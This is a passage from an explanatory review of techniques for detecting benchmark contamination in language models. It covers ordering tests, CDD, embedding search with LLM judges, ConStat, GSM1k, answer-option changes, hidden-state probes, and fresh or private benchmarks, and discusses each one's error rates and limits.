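A tiny p-value is strong evidence only if the published order was random. Oren and colleagues found that the test flagged 14 MMLU files on at least one of two control models, although neither model could have trained on them. One was older than MMLU and the other had trained only on biomedical papers. The files probably had some order of their own, such as related questions placed next to each other. Benchmark creators can prevent this by shuffling the questions before release and saying that they did.

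The test can't detect items that a model met one at a time. By the chain rule, the log probability of the file is

log P(item 1) + log P(item 2 | item 1) + log P(item 3 | items 1 and 2) + …

Training on a web page that contains only the ducks problem makes that problem more probable, but by about the same amount wherever it stands in the file. The difference in probability between the published order and the shuffled orders therefore stays near zero. The same happens if the training data contains every item but in a different order. Braun adds that the test can miss a benchmark stored in a different file format.

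Paraphrased benchmark items are normally scattered through the training data, so the model can't learn their order. If someone paraphrased the whole file and kept its order, the model could learn the sequence of topics, such as which one follows a question about ducks. This might help it with the official text, but probably only slightly.

Yao and colleagues found no clear sign of such an effect. Of their 42 models trained on translated test sets, one had a p-value below 0.05, and about two would be expected to by chance. The test also detected only two of the six models trained on the English test sets, both trained on MathQA. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on a test set, even a verbatim copy.

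### Repeated answers that are nearly identical

The last kind of test examines the model's output without comparing it with the benchmark. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Generalization or Memorization*. Their test, CDD ("contamination detection via output distribution"), looks for questions that the model answers in nearly the same words every time.

The auditor first has the model generate one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then samples 50 more answers with some randomness. A sample counts as nearly identical to the first answer if turning one into the other takes no more edits than 5% of the length of the longest sample, or five edits if that sample is 100 tokens long. CDD flags the question if more than 1% of the samples are nearly identical, so one sample in 50 is enough.

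Dong and colleagues argue that such repetition is very unlikely without memorisation. If a model gives each of its preferred tokens a probability of 0.95, the chance that a sample follows the same 100 tokens is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But the chance rises to 37% if each token's probability is 0.99, or to 36% if it stays at 0.95 and the answer is only 20 tokens long. A model may therefore give nearly identical answers to a question that is easy for it, even if the question was not in its training data.

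This makes their best-known result hard to interpret. With stricter settings, CDD flagged 41% of HumanEval tasks for a late-2023 version of ChatGPT, and none of 90 newer programming problems from the CodeForces website. The model solved 72% of the HumanEval tasks and only 8% of the new ones, so it may simply have been more certain about HumanEval. When Dong and colleagues translated the HumanEval tasks and changed their function signatures and example tests, CDD flagged only 11% of them, but the model also solved fewer (47%).

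In principle, CDD has an advantage for reworded copies because it compares the model's answers with one another, so the training text doesn't have to contain the official solution. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on leaked items for up to 20 passes, sometimes using reworded items with different correct solutions. They report that CDD still worked on the reworded items, while the other tests they tried had serious difficulties.

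Sela tested CDD in March 2026 on three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, using verbatim copies. The table shows CDD's accuracy on the largest model after three training passes. Guessing would give 50%. Sela chose the threshold most favourable to CDD.

| Training method | Copies of each item | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light LoRA (0.19% of parameters) | 1 | 50% | 53% | 50% |
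| | 10 | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Heavier LoRA (5.9%) | 1 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| | 5 | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| | 10 | 92% | 84% | 83% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1 | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| | 5 | 51% | 58% | 51% |
| | 10 | 96% | 72% | 51% |

With one copy of each item, CDD did no better than guessing under any training method, although perplexity identified every GSM8K item correctly after full fine-tuning. More training could make up for a lighter method. With ten copies and light LoRA, CDD reached 92% on GSM8K after 20 passes. Changing the number of samples, the amount of randomness or the similarity limit did not make CDD work where it had failed.

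One GSM8K problem asks how many crayons Martha has after losing half of her 18 and buying 20 more. A model given light LoRA training on ten copies of the problem answered 42 on one attempt and 38 on another. A fully fine-tuned model wrote out the official solution both times, ending in 29. Although both models had trained on the problem equally often, only the fully fine-tuned one had memorised it well enough for CDD to detect.

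Sela's models are very small, which may explain why Dong and colleagues had more success. Light LoRA trains about 4 million parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 98,000 in Sela's smallest. Larger models could therefore begin to recall text verbatim sooner, but they are also more likely to give nearly identical answers to easy questions they have never seen.

CDD's advantage on reworded copies probably also depends on whether the copies of a problem share a solution. Dong and colleagues gave each reworded problem one alternative solution and often repeated it many times, so the model could learn to reproduce that solution. If a corpus instead contains several paraphrases of a problem, each solved differently, the model's samples should differ more from one another, even if it has learned how to solve the problem.

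## Methods that compare meaning or performance instead of wording

A contamination test can compare the meaning of texts, a model's scores on different sets of questions, or the model's internal activity, rather than exact wording. These methods catch contamination that a search for shared wording misses, but they also make errors, because two texts can be similar without being the same item, and a new question can be harder than the one it replaces.

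### Embedding search and its threshold

Embedding search compares the vectors that represent the meaning of two texts. The usual measure of how close two vectors are is cosine similarity, which depends on their directions and not on their lengths:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (length of a × length of b)

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, this gives (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

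The simplest test flags every training text whose similarity to a benchmark item exceeds a threshold. Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited all the MMLU subjects they examined. Unrelated questions in abstract algebra resemble one another closely, so a threshold of 0.4 flags many of them. A threshold of 0.8 works for algebra but misses reworded sociology questions.

They therefore used similarity only to choose candidates. For each test item, their program finds the k most similar training texts, and GPT-4 reads each pair and decides whether the two are the same item. The part of the FLAN data they searched has 184,000 texts and MMLU has 14,042 questions, which makes about 2.6 billion pairs, but with k = 1, GPT-4 had to read only 14,042 of them.

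The table shows the F1 scores from 2023 for the reworded MMLU questions on which the 10-gram search had scored zero. Both embedding searches used a threshold of 0.5.

| Subject and language of the copy | Standard embeddings | Multilingual embeddings | Search plus GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, English | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.960 |
| Algebra, Chinese | 0.179 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Sociology, English | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.940 |
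| Sociology, Chinese | 0.020 | 1 | 0.950 |
| US history, English | 0.805 | 0.111 | 0.970 |
| US history, Chinese | 0 | 0.985 | 0.980 |

Standard embeddings handled English paraphrases well but missed nearly all the translations. Multilingual embeddings caught the translations but at most 11 of the 100 English paraphrases in US history. This figure may be a mistake, since a model that matches Chinese translations almost perfectly seems unlikely to fail on English paraphrases of the same questions. The judge was the only method that did well throughout. It scored between 0.974 and 0.995 on rewritten HumanEval solutions, where standard embeddings fell from 0.938 for Python to 0.774 for C.

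These scores overstate how well the judge works in a real search, because the pairs that were not copies were random. In a real search, the judge compares the most similar texts in the corpus, which are much harder to tell from true copies than random ones are.

### How often the judge is wrong

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the same kind of search on Olmo 3's training data with newer models. Below a cosine similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs they examined were semantic duplicates. The rate rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. The judge is therefore necessary even for the closest matches, because 15–40% of them were not duplicates.

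The researchers labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the errors of the judge, Gemini 3 Flash. It accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs in which both texts set the same task. It did worse when the training problem was more general than the test problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates.

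The judge is therefore much better at recognising a paraphrase than at recognising that one problem contains another. But the 30.4% is only seven pairs out of 23, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 53%.

As with membership tests, false positives do the most harm when real matches are rare. Suppose a judge misses 30% of duplicates and wrongly accepts 5.5% of other pairs. If 400 of 1,000 candidates are duplicates, nearly 90% of the judge's matches are correct. If only 20 are duplicates, the judge accepts 14 of them and about 54 false matches. The recheck by a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, reduced this problem.

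The search stage can also miss duplicates, and the judge checks only the matches that the search retrieves. The researchers found a duplicate for 75.9% of CodeForces problems by checking 100 matches from each dataset, though some of the extra matches could be false. They would have found one for 28.4% if they had checked only the closest match. They also left out chunks of text shorter than 50 tokens, so the search would have missed a one-line question standing alone.

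Embedding the 260 gigabytes of text took about two days on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. The pretraining part of that text was a 1% sample, so embedding the full pretraining data at the same speed would take those eight chips around 200 days. Most outside researchers could not do this, but a developer with 1,000 such chips could finish in under two days.

Judging the candidates adds to the cost. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that someone release a small open model for this job, and they trained two prototypes on the judge's labels. On held-out pairs, the CodeForces prototype found 84% of the duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicate pairs. The MBPP prototype found 89% and wrongly flagged 3 of 420. The prototypes probably also learned some of the judge's mistakes.

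### Comparing scores on different questions

Someone without the training data can still test whether a model does suspiciously well on the official questions. The table illustrates this with invented scores for four models on four sets of questions, which are assumed to be equally difficult. Without any exposure to the benchmark, every model would score 50%.

| What the model gained from training on test material | Official questions | Reworded questions | New questions of the same kind | Another benchmark for the same skill |
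|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Answers tied to the official wording | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Answers to the items in any wording | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| A way of solving this benchmark's items | 80 | 80 | 80 | 50 |

In practice the sets differ in difficulty, so a model may score lower on new questions simply because they are harder. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) corrects for this by running other models on both sets.

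Suppose four reference models score 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% on the comparison questions, and their scores on the official questions, in ascending order, are 12%, 24%, 37% and 55%. A model that scores 60% on the comparison questions matches the third-lowest score there, so its expected official score is the third-lowest official score, 37%. If it scores 72% on the official questions, the unexplained excess is 35 percentage points. The real procedure uses about 20 reference models and a random guesser, and fits a smooth curve through the matched scores. It then resamples both the models and the questions to calculate a p-value.

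Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination by this excess, so a model that trained on every test item without benefiting counts as clean. A model can count as contaminated even if it never trained on a test item, for example because its developer tried hundreds of versions and released the one with the best benchmark score.

They tested the method on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark items or paraphrases of them. It flagged 60 of them when it compared official questions with new ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. The best likelihood test flagged 43, even with its threshold tuned on questions known to be clean. Because all 61 models had trained on test material, these figures do not measure how often the method would flag a clean model.

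### Matching the difficulty by hand

The other solution is to write new questions that are as similar as possible to the official ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Working without help from any language model, human writers produced 2,108 problems, each with a specified number of solution steps. The final set, GSM1k, contains the 1,205 problems that remained after independent solvers and reviewers had checked them and the researchers had matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K.

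Several checks suggest that the new problems closely match those in GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 of the new ones. Two language models older than GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drop from GSM8K to GSM1k was about 8 percentage points. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a drop did not mean that a model could only recite answers.

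Small gaps on this test mean little. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on both sets, chance alone will produce a gap of more than three points about one time in 20. The new problems may also be slightly easier than those in GSM8K, which could hide a small inflation in GSM8K scores. There is some sign of this in the human results, and some Claude models scored higher on the new problems than on GSM8K.

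Despite their results, the leading models may still have seen GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues consider that the developers were more careful with the data, or that the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

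Braun adds that the model may have memorised items, it may have adapted to GSM8K's style, or the new problems may be harder in some way that nobody matched. Any of these could produce a gap. A quick first check is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their text alone. If it succeeds, the sets are imperfectly matched, and the classifier shows which features differ.

### When the model does well on both versions

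Comparing official questions with reworded ones fails in the same case as n-gram search. A model that trained on several paraphrases of the ducks problem will probably answer another one correctly. Among 18 models fine-tuned on GSM8K, Dekoninck and colleagues found that the comparison missed only the models trained on paraphrases and those trained for a single pass.

The reworded comparison underestimated score inflation even in the models where it detected it. When the researchers switched to entirely new questions, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large. Training on the official wording had evidently also helped the models answer rewordings of the same questions.

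This limits how well rewriting can make a leaked benchmark usable again. In *Inference-Time Decontamination*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on half of the GSM8K and MMLU test questions, then had GPT-4 rewrite the leaked questions before testing. For GSM8K, GPT-4 changed the story but kept the numbers and the calculation. For MMLU, it replaced words with synonyms. In one version it rewrote only the questions that Min-K% flagged as training data, and in the other it rewrote all of them. The table gives accuracy in percent; the MMLU scores come from a sample.

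| Benchmark | Leaked questions as published | Flagged questions rewritten | All questions rewritten | Questions the model had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.1 | 30.9 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| MMLU | 87.5 | 70.9 | 61.3 | 53.6 |

Rewriting only the flagged questions removed slightly less than half of the difference in accuracy between leaked and unseen questions. Rewriting every question removed 53% of it on GSM8K and 77% on MMLU. When only flagged questions were rewritten, part of the difference remained because Min-K% flagged only 62.7% of the leaked GSM8K questions, even though the model had trained on them word for word. The rest remained because the model kept some of its gain when a question's story changed. The unseen GSM8K questions are also an imperfect baseline, because the training changed accuracy on them too, from 12.6% beforehand.

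Testing a model on new questions detects contamination that testing it on reworded ones misses, but both methods fail when training on the benchmark raises scores on the comparison questions by as much. Training on duplicates of half of MuSR raised Olmo 3's score on the other half by about 20 points too, so comparing its scores on official mysteries and new ones from the same generator would presumably have shown no gap.

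Detecting that kind of gain requires a different benchmark for the same skill, which introduces more possible explanations for a score gap besides contamination. Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA and found that Phi-2 scored 36 points more than expected on GSM8K. They suspect that the format was responsible. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their MathQA test required it to choose an option immediately, which puts a small model trained to reason in steps at a disadvantage.

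If most of the reference models have also trained on reworded copies, their official scores are inflated too, and so is the score they predict for the model being tested. Dekoninck and colleagues accept this limitation because relative scores are enough for choosing between models, but such scores can't establish what any of the models can do.

### Changing the answer options

Yao and colleagues' easier benchmarks, which use correct answers to other questions as the wrong options, can also test for contamination. In the Reuben sandwich question, for instance, a date, a chemical formula and the name of a treaty might replace turkey, bologna and pepperoni. This should make the question easier for a clean model, but a model that has only learned which answers are correct will recognise all four options as correct answers.

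The two clean models improved on all three benchmarks, by 6 to 26 percentage points. Of the 42 models trained on translated test sets, 41 improved by less than the clean model they started from. The exception was a Llama 3 model trained on the German version of ARC-Challenge. Most of the 42 got worse on MMLU and ARC-Challenge. This method did much better than the completion and ordering tests on the same models.

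An auditor of a released model, though, has no clean copy to compare it with. Yao and colleagues compared well-known models with one another, but the typical gain varied widely, from 4 to 42 points on ARC-Challenge. They flagged Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points, but its original score was 23.8%, slightly below what guessing would give. A model that had memorised the answers should have scored far higher, so a problem with the question format seems more likely. They also considered GLM4 suspicious on ARC-Challenge because it gained only 5.5 points, but it started at 86.4% and had little room to improve.

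A more recent method tests models on deliberately damaged questions. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) have one copy of a model pass a question to a second copy, which answers it. In the baseline, the first copy passes on the whole question. In the noisy version, several copies each delete parts of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant text, and the answering copy sees their combined output. They argue that a model should not score higher on damaged questions than on intact ones unless the fragments trigger recall of the benchmark. Several of the models they tested did score higher on the damaged questions.

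That inference is weaker than the ones based on new questions. Several rewrites together can state a question more clearly than one, and a model rewriting a question may give away part of the answer. The test also used only 100 questions, so a gain of three points would be a net change of three answers.

### Looking inside the model

Memorisation might leave a trace in a model's hidden states even when it does not show in the probabilities of particular words. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at each layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. To detect contamination, it learns to distinguish benchmark questions from questions the model has not seen.

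However, the probe will use any difference between the two sets, including topic or style. Braun reports that an earlier probe reached an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA, whose old and new articles are easy to tell apart by their words. On models with randomly chosen benchmark items planted in their training data once or twice, the same probe reached only 0.54 and 0.52.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun sets out a stricter procedure. The probe uses the hidden state from before the model receives the answer, because otherwise it could pick up how well the model can solve the question. A second classifier, which never uses the model's hidden states, measures how much the texts alone differ. This classifier was right about 86% of the time on WikiMIA, so the procedure gives no verdict there.

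Subtracting the second classifier's accuracy from the probe's seems the obvious next step, but it failed in simulations. Depending on how many features the second classifier used, the test wrongly reported contamination between 3% and 99% of the time. Braun therefore compares the probe's accuracy between layers:

T = Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − B_ℓ), where the weights w_ℓ add up to zero

A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ. B_ℓ is its accuracy at the same layer when separating two halves of the unseen set. Because the weights sum to zero, adding the same amount to every layer's accuracy leaves T unchanged. To see how large T could be by chance, Braun shuffles the labels of the two sets many times and refits the probe each time.

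The procedure found nothing on four comparisons of training and held-out text from the Pile. Braun then tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Oren and colleagues had trained on a random subset of the items in PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations. The rest of the file served as the unseen set, so the two sets differed only by chance. One of four comparisons initially looked significant (p = 0.0075), but it involved items repeated seven times, while items repeated 50 times gave no significant result. The estimate of B_ℓ also varied between random splits by more than the test's own chance variation. When Braun allowed for this, p rose to 0.0745.

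Probes might detect reworded copies because a hidden state could in principle respond to a question's meaning in any wording, but nobody has shown this yet. Braun planned an experiment with paraphrased exposure but has not run it. The failure to detect 50 verbatim copies is not encouraging, although it comes from one model and one benchmark, and a simple linear probe could miss a more complicated trace.

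Even a working probe would have limited uses. It requires access to the model's internals, which rules out closed models, and a well-matched set of unseen questions, which most benchmarks lack. Braun also notes that a developer could remove the trace without removing the benefit.

### Fresh, private and renewed questions

Keeping copies out of the training data may be easier than finding them afterwards. Yang and colleagues call for questions that are used once, like those in weekly programming contests. If people write a question after a model's training ends, the model cannot have trained on a copy of it in any wording or language.

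A model tested on newly written questions can still have trained on equivalent ones that somebody wrote earlier, which is a serious problem for simple tasks. An exercise such as flattening a nested list, which is in MBPP, would already have had duplicates in a large training corpus when it was written. New questions protect best against contamination when they are also unusual.

Changing the numbers in old problems takes less work than writing new ones. This protects against memorised answers, since Janet earns a different amount if her ducks lay 20 eggs, but a model that has memorised the method can still apply it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that such variants cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems.

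Keeping questions private stops them from spreading across the web, where someone might paraphrase or translate them. But an evaluator can test a closed model only by sending it the questions, which reveals them to the company that runs it. As a precaution, Zhang and colleagues reserved a few problems that had passed every check instead of including them in GSM1k. They also promised to publish the full set by June 2025 so that others could inspect it. Any private benchmark involves a trade-off between limiting the spread of its questions and letting outsiders check them.

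Regularly renewing a benchmark's questions leaves less time for copies to accumulate. Zhu and colleagues note that LiveBench, for instance, releases new questions every month. This requires continuous work, and scores from different months are comparable only if the difficulty stays the same.

Braun suggests that benchmark creators should set aside a random subset of items before release. The hidden items then differ from the public ones only by chance, which removes the uncertainty about difficulty that affects GSM1k. If a model later does much better on the public items, it was probably exposed to them, whether in their original wording or another. The comparison cannot detect a gain that extends to the hidden items as well.

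Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same domain. If a model improves on the target but not on the control, the improvement is probably specific to the target. For this to work, the model must score well above chance on the control, which Olmo 3 did not do on TrueDetective. The control must also be uncontaminated, because training on reworded copies of both benchmarks will raise both scores.
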